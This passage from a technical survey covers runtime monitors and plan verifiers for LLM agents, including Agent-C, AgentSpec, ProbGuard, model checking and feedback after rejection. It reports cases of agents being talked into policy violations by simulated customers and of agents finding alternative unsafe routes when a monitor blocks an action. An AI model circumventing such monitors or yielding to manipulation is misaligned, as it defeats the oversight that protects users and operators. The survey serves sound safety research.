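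Constrained decoding replaces the estimated chance of success with a strict yes or no. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues apply it to drones that visit rooms and robot arms that sort blocks. In one example, the drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. After writing "Goto", the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. It picks A, which puts the automaton in a state from which it can't reach an accepting state. SELP then sets the probability of A to zero and rescales the others to add up to one, raising B to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the model picks again. A drone can fly to any room at any time, so it can nearly always follow a path that the automaton allows, and dead ends like the one in the kitchen are rare.

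Wu and colleagues added constrained decoding to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on good plans. This raised its safe success rate from 80.8% to 95.2% on the drone tasks and from 69.6% to 93.6% on the block tasks. Planning time roughly doubled, to between six and eight seconds. Some of the remaining failures probably come from translating the user's sentence into a formula. The plans obey the formula, but the formula matched the sentence in only 98.0% of drone commands and 95.2% of block commands.

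A tool call has a name and several arguments, so masking a single word isn't enough. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which handles whole calls. One of its rules for an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer by email before reading an order, and the result must match the order's owner.

Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time, discarding any argument of the wrong type. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the database facts that the rules refer to, adds the call to the log, and passes everything to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a finite continuation of the log that satisfies every rule. If one exists, Agent-C sends the call to the tool. If not, Agent-C erases the text back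 to the tool's name before the call reaches the tool, and the model tries again. The solver has a two-minute limit, and a timeout blocks the call because Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds a valid continuation.

Like the automaton, the solver doesn't model how the tools work. It can assume whatever future database contents would satisfy the rules, so dead ends remain possible. Unlike Safety Chip, Agent-C ends the run and labels it an error if the model writes a closing message while a required call is still missing. Its formal guarantee covers only runs that end without that label.

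Erasing part of a call requires access to the model's word probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. For their models, Agent-C rejects the whole call and sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both methods gave 100% conformance, but erasing had a higher safe success rate, 42.1% against 36.5% on shop tasks and 39.3% against 36.7% on airline tasks. Erasing also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

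### Rules that fire on an event

Many monitors for tool calls are simpler than Agent-C and use rules of the form "when this happens, and these conditions hold, do that". Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for such rules. The two kitchen rules might look like this, with condition names made up for the example:

```
rule @no_open_beside_lit_stove
trigger open
check   is_fridge
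        stove_is_on
enforce stop
end

rule @close_before_finishing
trigger agent_finish
check   fridge_is_open
enforce invoke_action(close fridge)
end
```

The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the environment, or the end of the task. Each condition is a short Python function that can read the user's request and the run's history. If all the conditions are true, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a prepared action. The second rule above uses a prepared action to add draft 3's missing Close step without calling the model again.

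These rules are easy to read, but each one covers only the events in its trigger. If the robot could also light the stove, it could break rule 1 by lighting it while the fridge is open, and the designer would need a separate rule to prevent that. The LTL formula covers both cases because it refers to the state rather than the action that led to it.

Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules for a simulated household robot and tested them on 250 hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot completed up to 79% of the tasks in a hazard category without the rules and none in any category with them. The rules came from the dataset's own risk descriptions, so this result shows how well-matched rules perform but is little evidence of how rules would handle unforeseen hazards. The success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three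 milliseconds, while a typical run took ten seconds or more.

Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec and Agent-C on the same customer-service tasks, with rules written from the same policies. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| System | Shop: conformance | Shop: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
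| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, which blocks every call that would break the rules it enforces. Safe success is more informative. By that measure, the more powerful system did better on shop tasks and slightly worse on airline tasks.

Stronger models gained less. On shop tasks, Agent-C raised the safe success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C made a larger difference in 17 shop tasks where a simulated customer tried to talk the agent into breaking the policy. Claude carried out the forbidden request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

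### Predicting a violation

An agent can be heading for trouble before it breaks any rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is cooking dinner when the user asks it to fetch a package from the porch. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out doesn't break this rule, but if a monitor waits until the tenth minute to intervene, the robot has no time to get back.

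ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe. Before deployment, it converts logs of earlier runs into a list of states, each a set of yes-or-no facts, and counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen 184 times while the stove was off, and it turned the stove on 31 of those times, so that step gets a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible step, because a step that never occurred in the logs may still happen. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

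The chain gives the probability of staying safe from any state. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 70% of the time and walks out 30% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time in 40% of cases and stays away too long in 60%. Let x be the chance of staying safe from the kitchen and y the chance from outside, and count turning the stove off as safe:

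x = 0.7 + 0.3y

y = 0.4x

The solution is x ≈ 0.80 and y ≈ 0.32. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability falls below a threshold the designer picks. It intervenes as the robot leaves the kitchen if the threshold is 0.5, or as soon as the stove is on if it is 0.9.

In the household tests, prompting the model again after a warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completions. The strictest setting, which halts the robot, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept fewer completions. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

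Lookahead determines whether a compliant way to finish exists, whereas ProbGuard estimates whether this particular agent will take it. The estimate depends on the quality of the logs, and it can become less accurate if a new model or a different prompt changes the agent's behavior. Some interventions will also be unnecessary. In the invented example, 32% of the robots that walk out would have stayed safe without intervention.

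### False blocks and missed violations

A pruner can block a good action or let a bad one through, and making it stricter usually reduces the second error but increases the first. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this trade-off on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that software agents use to operate a computer. Of these, 1,986 were valid and the rest contained a deliberate error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, or an option that the program doesn't accept.

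| What the verifier checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program, syntax and long options (such as `--all`) | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Program, syntax and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping one ambiguous type of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks never wrongly block a command because they use the computer itself to determine with certainty whether a program exists and whether a command parses. The option check relies on a list extracted from each program's help text, and all 198 of its false alarms came from real options missing from that list.

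The improvement in the last row has no apparent downside partly because of how Althoubi built the test. The verifier skips options that start with a single dash followed by several letters, and none of the deliberate errors had that form. If an agent made such errors, the verifier would miss them.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many commands are invalid. Four out of five commands in the test were invalid, but a competent agent makes far fewer mistakes. If it got one command in 50 wrong, then out of 1,000 commands the verifier in the last row would catch about 19 of the 20 bad ones but also flag about 69 good ones, so most of its alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command if the program doesn't exist or the syntax is broken, but only giving a warning if an option looks wrong.

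The way an agent expresses an action can matter as much as the verifier's strictness. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to Python files. When an edit identified its target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the files were corrupted without an error message. If an edit instead quotes the code it replaces, the verifier can compare that code with the file. A strict version of this check misplaced only one edit in 8,320 trials. But when a file had changed since the agent read it, the strict version applied only 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for a looser version that misplaced 2.3%.

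Some conditions are too vague for exact checks, such as whether a window is ready for a click. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, show a screenshot to a second model and ask whether the action should run now. They block the action if the probability of "no" is at least 0.78. With one such model, the check interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked. With another, it let through only six of the 24 but interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs. Each check took about 1.5 seconds.

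In some systems, people make the final decision, so false alarms waste their time. In the AgentSpec tests with a code-writing agent, the rules flagged 333 programs for human review. The reviewers judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

False blocks also come from badly written rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, and its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another of its rules missed a kettle full of wine on the stove.

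Whether a false block or a missed violation is worse depends on the action. Wrongly blocking a file read adds one extra step, while a payment that violates a rule may be impossible to undo. A designer can therefore set a strict threshold for irreversible actions and a loose one for the rest.

### Why masking alone leads to similar proposals

Masking an action gives the model no information about why it was wrong. As Yang and colleagues point out, the model's own probabilities stay the same, so its next choice is likely to resemble the one just removed. In the SELP example, setting the probability of landmark A to zero raises B from 0.19 to 0.76 and D from 0.04 to 0.16. Both grow by a factor of four, so B remains almost five times as likely as D. If the model preferred A because it misread the task, the same misreading still determines how it ranks B and D.

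In the kitchen, a model that has not accounted for the stove proposes Open. When the monitor masks Open, the model gets no new information about the stove, so it may next propose PutIn, or another way of opening the door if the robot has one, and nothing prompts it to deal with the stove.

The problem is smaller when the choices form a short, fixed list. With constrained decoding but no training on good plans, SELP still completed 77.8% of drone tasks safely, because ruling out forbidden rooms eventually leaves an allowed one. But ruling out rooms doesn't make the route efficient, and these safe plans took 968 time steps on average, compared with 582 for the trained model.

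An agent that writes free text has many more ways to repeat a blocked action, such as using an alternative delete command that *SOTERIA*'s office rule does not block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

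Sending the same prompt again has the same weakness, and a model that always chooses its most likely answer may return the same call. Agent-C therefore penalises the rejected text when it resamples, and after a fixed number of failures it adds an error message to the prompt. Safety Chip explains which rule was broken after every rejection, before the model chooses its next action.

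## Verifying a whole plan before the first action

Pruning checks actions one at a time, so it may find a mistake only after the agent has taken an action it can't undo. If the model writes the complete plan first, a verifier can test every step and branch before the agent acts.

### What a full check catches

Some plans break a rule by leaving a step out. For example, one of the office rules that He and colleagues enforce requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks one call at a time can block a bad write, but if the agent never proposes the read, the monitor has no call to block and can at most refuse to let the agent finish. A whole-plan verifier rejects the plan before the first action because at least one path to a successful end has no read after the write.

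Verifying the whole plan also reveals dead ends earlier. In the kitchen, a verifier that replays all of draft 2 reaches the unsafe Open step while the real robot is still at the counter, where it can turn the stove off. Lookahead would prevent the same mistake, but it has to search all possible continuations, while the verifier follows only the one the model wrote.

A fault in a plan with branches can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the robot opens the fridge and looks for a free shelf. If it finds one, it puts the salmon in and closes the door. If it doesn't, it stops and calls for help, leaving the door open. In a household with a half-empty fridge, the robot could run this plan for months without breaking a rule. A full check tests both branches and finds the open door before the first run.

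### Replaying a fixed plan

The simplest way to check a plan without branches is to replay it as the precondition gate does, then test whether the final state meets the goal. VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, does this. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). Because it tests the goal, VAL rejects a plan consisting only of Done, which the gate would accept.

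VAL checks only what the PDDL files contain. The salmon files contain neither kitchen rule, so VAL would accept drafts 2 and 3. In this small kitchen, the designer can fix that by adding "the stove is off" to the preconditions of Open and "the fridge is closed" to the goal. This works because no action lights the stove and rule 2 depends only on the last state. Rules about the order of events in the middle of a plan are harder to express this way.

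Replay is harder when actions take time. VAL splits a timed action into its start, its end and the conditions that must hold in between, because a condition can hold at both ends and still fail in the middle. Suppose that t hours into a four-hour job, a robot's battery charge is t² − 4t + 3 units above its safe minimum. This margin is 3 units at the start and end, but −1 after two hours. VAL therefore solves for when the margin crosses zero, here at one hour and three hours, and reports the interval between them. Howey and colleagues needed this for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery was charging from sunlight while several activities drained it.

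### Model checking a plan against temporal rules

A model checker takes a temporal rule and a description of a system, and searches for a run of the system that breaks the rule. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a plan written in English into such a description, called a Kripke structure. A Kripke structure consists of a set of states, the initial states, the allowed moves between states, and the facts true in each state. A counter called `stage` keeps the plan's steps in order.

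Here is draft 3 of the salmon plan in the input language of the model checker NuSMV, cut down to the facts that matter for rule 2:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage       : 0..5;
  fridge_open : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(stage)       := 0;
  next(stage)       := case stage < 5 : stage + 1;  TRUE : 5;  esac;
  init(fridge_open) := FALSE;
  next(fridge_open) := case stage = 3 : TRUE;  TRUE : fridge_open;  esac;
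LTLSPEC G (fridge_open -> F !fridge_open)
```

Stages 0 to 4 represent TurnOff, Pick, MoveTo, Open and PutIn. NuSMV interprets LTL over infinite runs, so the model stays at stage 5 forever after the plan ends. For rules built from G and F, repeating the last state gives the same result as checking the rule on the finite plan. NuSMV rejects draft 3 and prints a counterexample in which the fridge opens after stage 3 and never closes.

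NuSMV can search for this counterexample by bounded model checking. It builds a logical formula that is true only if some run of k steps begins in an initial state, follows the allowed moves and breaks the rule. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the rule holds for all runs of k steps, which is enough for a plan with a fixed number of steps.

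In their encoding, Ramani and colleagues attach each action's preconditions to its effects, so an action whose preconditions fail changes nothing. If draft 4 contained a second TurnOff at the fridge, that step would be infeasible, but the encoded plan would still reach the goal. They also write the goal as F(goal), so a plan passes even if it puts the salmon in the fridge and then takes it out again. To catch both faults, the designer has to require each action's preconditions to hold at its stage and the goal to hold at the last stage.

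A fixed plan in a predictable world has only one run, so model checking it adds nothing to replaying it with the two automata. Model checking is more useful when something else can change. Suppose a person may switch the stove on or off after any of draft 4's six actions. The plan now has 2⁶ = 64 possible runs but only 13 different states, one at the start and two after each action. The model checker stores states rather than runs, and it soon finds one in which someone lights the stove while the fridge is open. The language model can't fix this by repairing the plan, because rule 1 now depends on a person the robot doesn't control. The designer has to limit the rule to the robot's own actions or assume that nobody touches the stove.

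*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people who don't know formal logic use model checking. GPT-4 fits the user's wishes to a small set of LTL templates and translates the resulting rules back into English for the user to confirm. It also translates its plan into the language of the model checker PRISM. If the plan breaks any rules, VeriPlan sends their names back to GPT-4, which has three attempts in total.

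In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, to another room, one at a time. P3 can't be left alone with either of the others. The obvious plan is to take P3 first, then P2, then P4. The counterexample shows the counsellor going back for P4 and leaving P2 alone with P3. A valid plan needs seven trips, including one halfway through to bring P3 back.

The formula that Lee and colleagues print for this rule would not catch the mistake. It forbids the bad pairings only until all four people are in the waiting room, and they are all there at the start, so every plan satisfies it. Users of their system, VeriPlan, can also set each rule's strictness with a slider. The system is less likely to include looser rules in a given check, so a plan it labels "valid" may have been checked against only some of the rules. The 12 people who tried VeriPlan rated its plans and usability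 higher with verification than without, but their ratings don't measure how many plans were correct.

### Proving conditions over a branching plan

Tool-using agents need plans that depend on information they don't have yet, such as the age of a booking. He et al. have the language model write each plan as a guarded transition system, which is a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition has at most one tool call and, where the plan branches, a guard, which is a condition that determines whether the agent takes that transition.

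Their example is a request to cancel a reservation. The policy has two rules here: the agent must first confirm that none of the flights has been flown, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. The model writes this plan:

| State | Facts established on arrival | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | the reservation number | fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | also the lookup tool's guarantee | compute `hrs`, the hours since booking | Check rules |
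| Check rules | also the time tool's guarantee | none | Cancel if `hrs` ≤ 24, Refuse if `hrs` > 24 |
| Cancel | also `hrs` ≤ 24 | cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | also the cancellation tool's guarantee | none | end, successful |
| Refuse | as at Check rules, with `hrs` > 24 | none | end, unable to proceed |

The verifier fills in the second column itself. It starts with the inputs and applies the same step along each transition:

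facts at next state = facts at current state + guard + what the action guarantees

If two transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their facts with "or", so later steps can rely only on what is true in both cases. It then uses these facts to test three properties with Dafny, a program that tries to prove such statements automatically.

To satisfy a tool's contract, the facts established before each call must imply the tool's precondition. For example, if a refund tool requires a positive amount, the proof for a plan that refunds `fare - fee` fails unless an earlier guard checks that the fare is larger than the fee.

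**Progress** requires at least one guard to be true in every situation that can arise. The guards at Check rules pass because any number is either at most 24 or above 24. If the model had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck. The verifier also rejects a plan with a state that no run can reach.

**Policy.** To check rules about the order of calls, the verifier keeps a simulated log for each tool the rules mention, recording the step number, inputs and result of every call. It adds to these logs as it follows the plan, and tests each policy rule at every end state.

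At Done, the log contains one cancellation. The first policy rule requires an earlier entry in the log of flown checks, for the same reservation and with the result "true". That log is empty, so Dafny reports an error at this rule. At Refuse, there has been no cancellation, so the rule holds. The verifier rejects the plan and identifies the failed rule without calling any airline tool.

Adding the missing call is not enough to repair the plan:

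| Version of the plan | Flown check before cancellation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | reject |
| Calls the tool but ignores its answer | result may be true or false | reject |
| Calls the tool and continues only if the answer is "true" | result is true | accept |

The second version would do no harm on most days, since few customers try to cancel a flight they have already taken, so a handful of test conversations could easily miss the fault. The proof fails because the plan does not rule out the answer "false".

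### Reusable sub-plans

The full cancellation policy has more exceptions than this example shows, and a customer may want a refund or a new booking in the same conversation. He et al. therefore keep a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, which they generate with a language model's help and verify in advance. Each sub-plan has a contract, just as each tool does. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model only has to connect the cancellation sub-plan to the refund sub-plan, and the verifier relies on their contracts without checking the steps inside them.

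They tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, allowing eight retries for each plan.

| | With sub-plans | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Planning turns with a verified plan | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| Verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Median number of states in a plan | 8 | 11 |

Sub-plans also changed the kind of failure. Without them, many drafts broke a policy rule and kept breaking it on later attempts, because the model would have had to redesign the plan. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which a model can fix from an error message. However, someone has to build the library first, and requests that fit none of the standard procedures benefit much less.

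### Actions that can fail

So far, we have assumed that an action always has its intended effect when its preconditions are true. Real grippers can drop things and wheels can slip, so it may be impossible to guarantee a rule such as "never hit the obstacle". The designer can instead require the robot to avoid the obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7.

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, test such requirements on a robot in a grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to the left or the right with probability 0.15 each. Suppose a route includes three moves on which a slip to one side would hit the obstacle. Ignoring the effect of harmless slips, the chance of avoiding it all three times is

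0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

which fails the requirement. A detour with only two such moves has a chance of 0.85² ≈ 0.72 and passes.

After a slip, the robot is no longer in the position for which the next step of a fixed plan was written. Arya and colleagues therefore have the language model write an ordered list of rules, such as "take any move that gets closer to the goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path". The list may allow several moves in the same position. PRISM calculates the probability of meeting the requirement if the robot makes the least favourable choice among them, so a list that passes meets it whichever allowed move the robot picks. In one example, a list's worst-case probability of visiting the goals in the right order is 0.793, below the required 0.8. The system asks the language model for a new list, which reaches 0.822.

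The same list can be reused on many maps, with a new check on each. Lists written by language models passed the check on about 90% of grid maps that the models had not seen, compared with at most 77% for lists and policies learned by other methods. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than using PRISM to compute a new strategy for the map.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the probability that a language model's own choices of action will break a rule. A program describes a state in words, asks the language model for an action, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability. The method works only if the language model's choice depends on the current state alone, and it has to query the language model about every state the agent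 could reach.

Research on agents that call software tools has hardly used this approach. In their August 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that checked an agent's plan with a tool like PRISM. A suitable rule for such a check might be that the probability of reading data without logging in stays below 0.01. One obstacle is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Arya and colleagues could set the slip rate because they built the grid, but an airline would have to estimate how often each of its tools fails.

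### What "verified" guarantees

A verified plan breaks none of the stated rules in any run that the verifier's model allows. How far this guarantee applies to real runs depends on the rules being right and on several other assumptions.

The verification holds only if the action model or tool contracts match what really happens and the starting state is correct. Some plans in *SOTERIA* call a language model to make a decision, such as picking flights with enough seats. The verifier assumes the answer will meet a stated condition. The system tests the condition when the answer arrives and halts if several attempts fail. The proof method also requires a plan without loops, so the model can't write a plan that retries a step until it works.

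The verifier may itself contain errors. VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations, which makes it hard to confirm that it follows the definition of PDDL exactly. Other researchers have therefore built plan validators inside a theorem prover, where they can prove the code correct.

Finally, the agent has to follow the plan. In *SOTERIA*'s usual mode, the language model that makes the calls sees the verified plan as a list of remaining steps but may depart from it. Without a runtime monitor, adding verification reduced violations on the airline tasks only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan, which prevents such departures but also blocks harmless requests. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, the agent can't look it up.

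### How the cost grows

Replaying a plan takes little compute because the work grows in proportion to the plan's length. But each new two-way branch can double the number of paths, so a plan with 15 branches in a row has up to 32,768. If those branches are divided equally among three sub-plans, the verifier can check each sub-plan separately, and the sub-plans contain only 3 × 32 = 96 paths in total. Verifiers usually merge paths that meet again instead of listing each one, but the merged facts become longer and harder to reason about. For a model checker, each extra true-or-false fact can double the number of states.

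Proofs about numbers and text can also fail because the solver runs out of time. He and colleagues allow ten seconds per state. If no draft passes every check, their system uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the runtime monitor for the rest. Their planner took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model, and five to eight seconds or more in the slowest 1% of turns.

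### Formal verifiers and model judges

Asking a language model whether a plan looks right is much less work. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) does this for household robots. A language model is first prompted to translate the task into LTL. In a second prompt, the model gets each action with its neighbours and some terms from the formula, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or to insert a missing one before it. No program checks the plan against the formula.

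The formula contributes little. For "heat water, add tea, serve", it requires only that each step happen eventually, so a robot that serves first could still satisfy it. When Grigorev and colleagues left out the translation, the average number of ordering errors rose only from 9.47 to 9.80 per plan. Without the model's review, it was 16.48. The review hardly helped with missing steps, which fell from 10.28 to 10.17 per plan.

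These counts come from comparing each plan with a single reference plan, position by position, so one extra step at the beginning makes nearly every later step count as an ordering error, even if the plan would work. The scores show that the judge made plans more like the references, but they don't measure how many plans it made executable.

Ramani and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on PlanBench plans that they knew to be valid or invalid. Each language model judged each plan itself and also wrote a formal model of it for NuSMV to check. They left out cases in which NuSMV couldn't read the file, but the last column below counts those cases as wrong.

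| Model | Method | Accuracy | No verdict | Accuracy if no verdict counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | judges directly | 80.4% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | writes a formal model | 52.1% | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 | judges directly | 99.6% | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | writes a formal model | 95.9% | 6.9% | 89.3% |

Both models did better without the formal step, which also took two to three times as long. GPT-5 even made the more dangerous error, accepting an invalid plan, slightly less often when it judged plans directly. Of the plans it accepted, 0.35% were invalid, compared with 0.56% with NuSMV.

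The errors almost certainly come from the models' translations, not from NuSMV. The result is therefore a good argument against having a language model write a new formal description for every plan, but much weaker evidence about a rule set that people have reviewed once and use for thousands of plans. PlanBench tasks are also small. Its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, according to Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5's accuracy may therefore not carry over to plans with hundreds of steps.

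A judge with 99.6% accuracy would be wrong about four plans in every thousand, with no sign of which four. That may be acceptable for a dinner schedule but not for payments. But a judge can also detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In a tea-making example from Grigorev and colleagues, it detected that the plan never adds tea. Using both makes sense if the judge can only add objections and never overrule the formal verifier.

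### Why not use a classical planner?

All the formal methods above need an action model, a goal and a set of rules. A classical planner can use the same description to find a plan that is valid by construction. So if the description is complete, the language model seems unnecessary, except perhaps to translate the user's request. LLM+P, a 2023 system, takes this approach and leaves the planning to a PDDL planner.

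The objection often comes with the claim that classical planners solve the standard benchmarks completely. That isn't true of the 360 tasks on which Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of the best planner. Even with 30 minutes per task, each of the three planners they tested left at least 126 unsolved. The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner overall | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
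|---|---|---|
| Miconic (elevators) | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 |

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with random letters, Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks, so it wasn't just relying on familiar words. GPT-5 was affected more and solved 152 tasks instead of 205. Stronger models have come out since.

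Planners run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. Planners are also still clearly better when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

Jiang and colleagues tested the division of labour recommended in the objection. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the PDDL task file, and the planner Fast Downward searched for a plan. They compared this setup with larger models that planned directly.

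| | Logistics | Zenotravel (air travel) | Blocksworld, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, planning directly | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, planning directly | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| Small model and Fast Downward | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because only one side had a planner. Their logistics tasks come from a collection that includes only tasks Fast Downward can solve, so with correct task files it should have solved all of them instead of 78%. Translation errors therefore account for the missing 22%, and they may affect more tasks than that, because some faulty files still have solutions.

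A classical planner needs a complete description of the task, which most designers don't have, but a verifier can work with less. A planner does only what the stated goal requires, so one told to fetch a beer may leave the fridge open. A language model can fill such gaps, and the verifier only has to enforce the rules that somebody has written. Many tasks also don't fit ordinary PDDL. One objection to LLM+P is that it can't handle rich data such as amounts and dates. A classical planner also requires a known starting state, but an airline agent has to check whether a flight has been flown.

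The objection is right for a warehouse with a fixed map, a short list of robot actions and goals that are easy to state. In that setting, a language model should translate the request and leave the search to a planner. In customer service or general household work, new facts emerge during the task and the rules cover only part of the job, so it is better for the language model to write the plan and a verifier to check it.

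When the full description exists but the tasks are too large for any one planner, the designer can use a language model and planners together. Picking the better of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three planners in each of the eight domains would have solved 282 of the 360 tasks, although that choice uses hindsight. VAL can check every plan the same way, whichever program wrote it.

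## What to tell the model after a rejection

When a verifier rejects a plan, it has usually identified where the plan failed and which rule it broke. The designer decides how much of this to include in the next prompt. A detailed message uses more tokens and takes more work to produce, and a wrong one can steer the model away from a good plan. It therefore matters which details improve the repair.

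### Five messages for one rejected plan

In draft 2 of the salmon plan, the robot picks up the salmon, moves to the fridge and opens it while the stove is still on. A verifier could return any of these messages, each of which adds to the one above it:

| What the verifier returns | Message |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "The verifier rejected this plan." |
| Failing step | "It failed at step 3, Open fridge." |
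| Broken rule | "Step 3 breaks rule 1: the fridge is never open while the stove is on." |
| Counterexample | "After step 3, the robot is at the fridge holding the salmon, the fridge is open and the stove is on." |
| Permitted alternatives | "Before step 2, the only action that can still lead to a valid plan is TurnOff stove." |

If the message contains only the failing step, the model may delete Open, which turns draft 2 back into draft 1. If it states the rule, the model will probably add TurnOff, but may put it just before Open, when the robot can no longer reach the stove. The counterexample includes the robot's position, so the model can avoid that mistake. With the list of alternatives, the model has almost nothing left to work out.

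That list is also the hardest to produce. At step 3, the gate and the monitor permit only MoveTo fridge and Done, and neither action helps. The verifier needs lookahead to find TurnOff. A list from a simple gate is useful mainly when the mistake and the failure happen at the same step.

A verifier can reject a plan even when no single step fails. Every action in draft 3 is permitted, but the plan ends with the fridge open. The verifier can still report the step that made a later action necessary: "Step 4 opens the fridge, and no later step closes it."

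### CAPE and precondition errors

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with robots, compared several levels of detail in the feedback. It prompted an early instruction-following model from OpenAI for one step at a time, and a smaller language model matched each step to the closest action the robot could perform. If the action's preconditions failed, the system added an error to the plan so far, such as "I am not holding cereal", followed by "A correct step would be to:". The planning model completed that sentence, in this case with "Grab cereal", and its answer became the next step. The planning model had no list of the robot's actions or their preconditions, so it had to infer the cause of the failure from the message and the earlier steps.

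Raman and colleagues tested the method on 100 household tasks in each of seven VirtualHome scenes, and on six tasks in two rooms with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. Paid raters judged whether a sample of the plans would accomplish the tasks.

| After a failed step | VirtualHome: executable | VirtualHome: correct | Spot: executable | Spot: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.5% | 38.2% | 41.6% | 16.7% |
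| Try the model's other suggestions | 76.4% | 38.9% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Name the failed action | 97.9% | 42.2% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Name the action and the unmet precondition | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| The same, with three worked corrections | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |

In VirtualHome, most of the improvement in executability came from the bare message "Task Failed". Naming the precondition added less than one percentage point. This detail mattered much more on Spot, but that result covers only 12 combinations of task and room, and the raters often disagreed about those plans.

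The best version also changed how the system matched text to actions. It reached 49.6% correct in VirtualHome, against 28.9% for SayCan, even though SayCan had perfect information about which actions were possible. More specific messages helped most with errors that one extra step could fix, and less with those that had no obvious remedy, such as too many objects on a table.

The row "Try the model's other suggestions" is a limited form of resampling. The system tried alternatives to the failed step but kept the steps before it, so it couldn't fix a mistake in them. In VirtualHome it needed an average of 7.7 corrections per plan, compared with 0.7 when the message named the unmet precondition.

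### Listing the permitted actions

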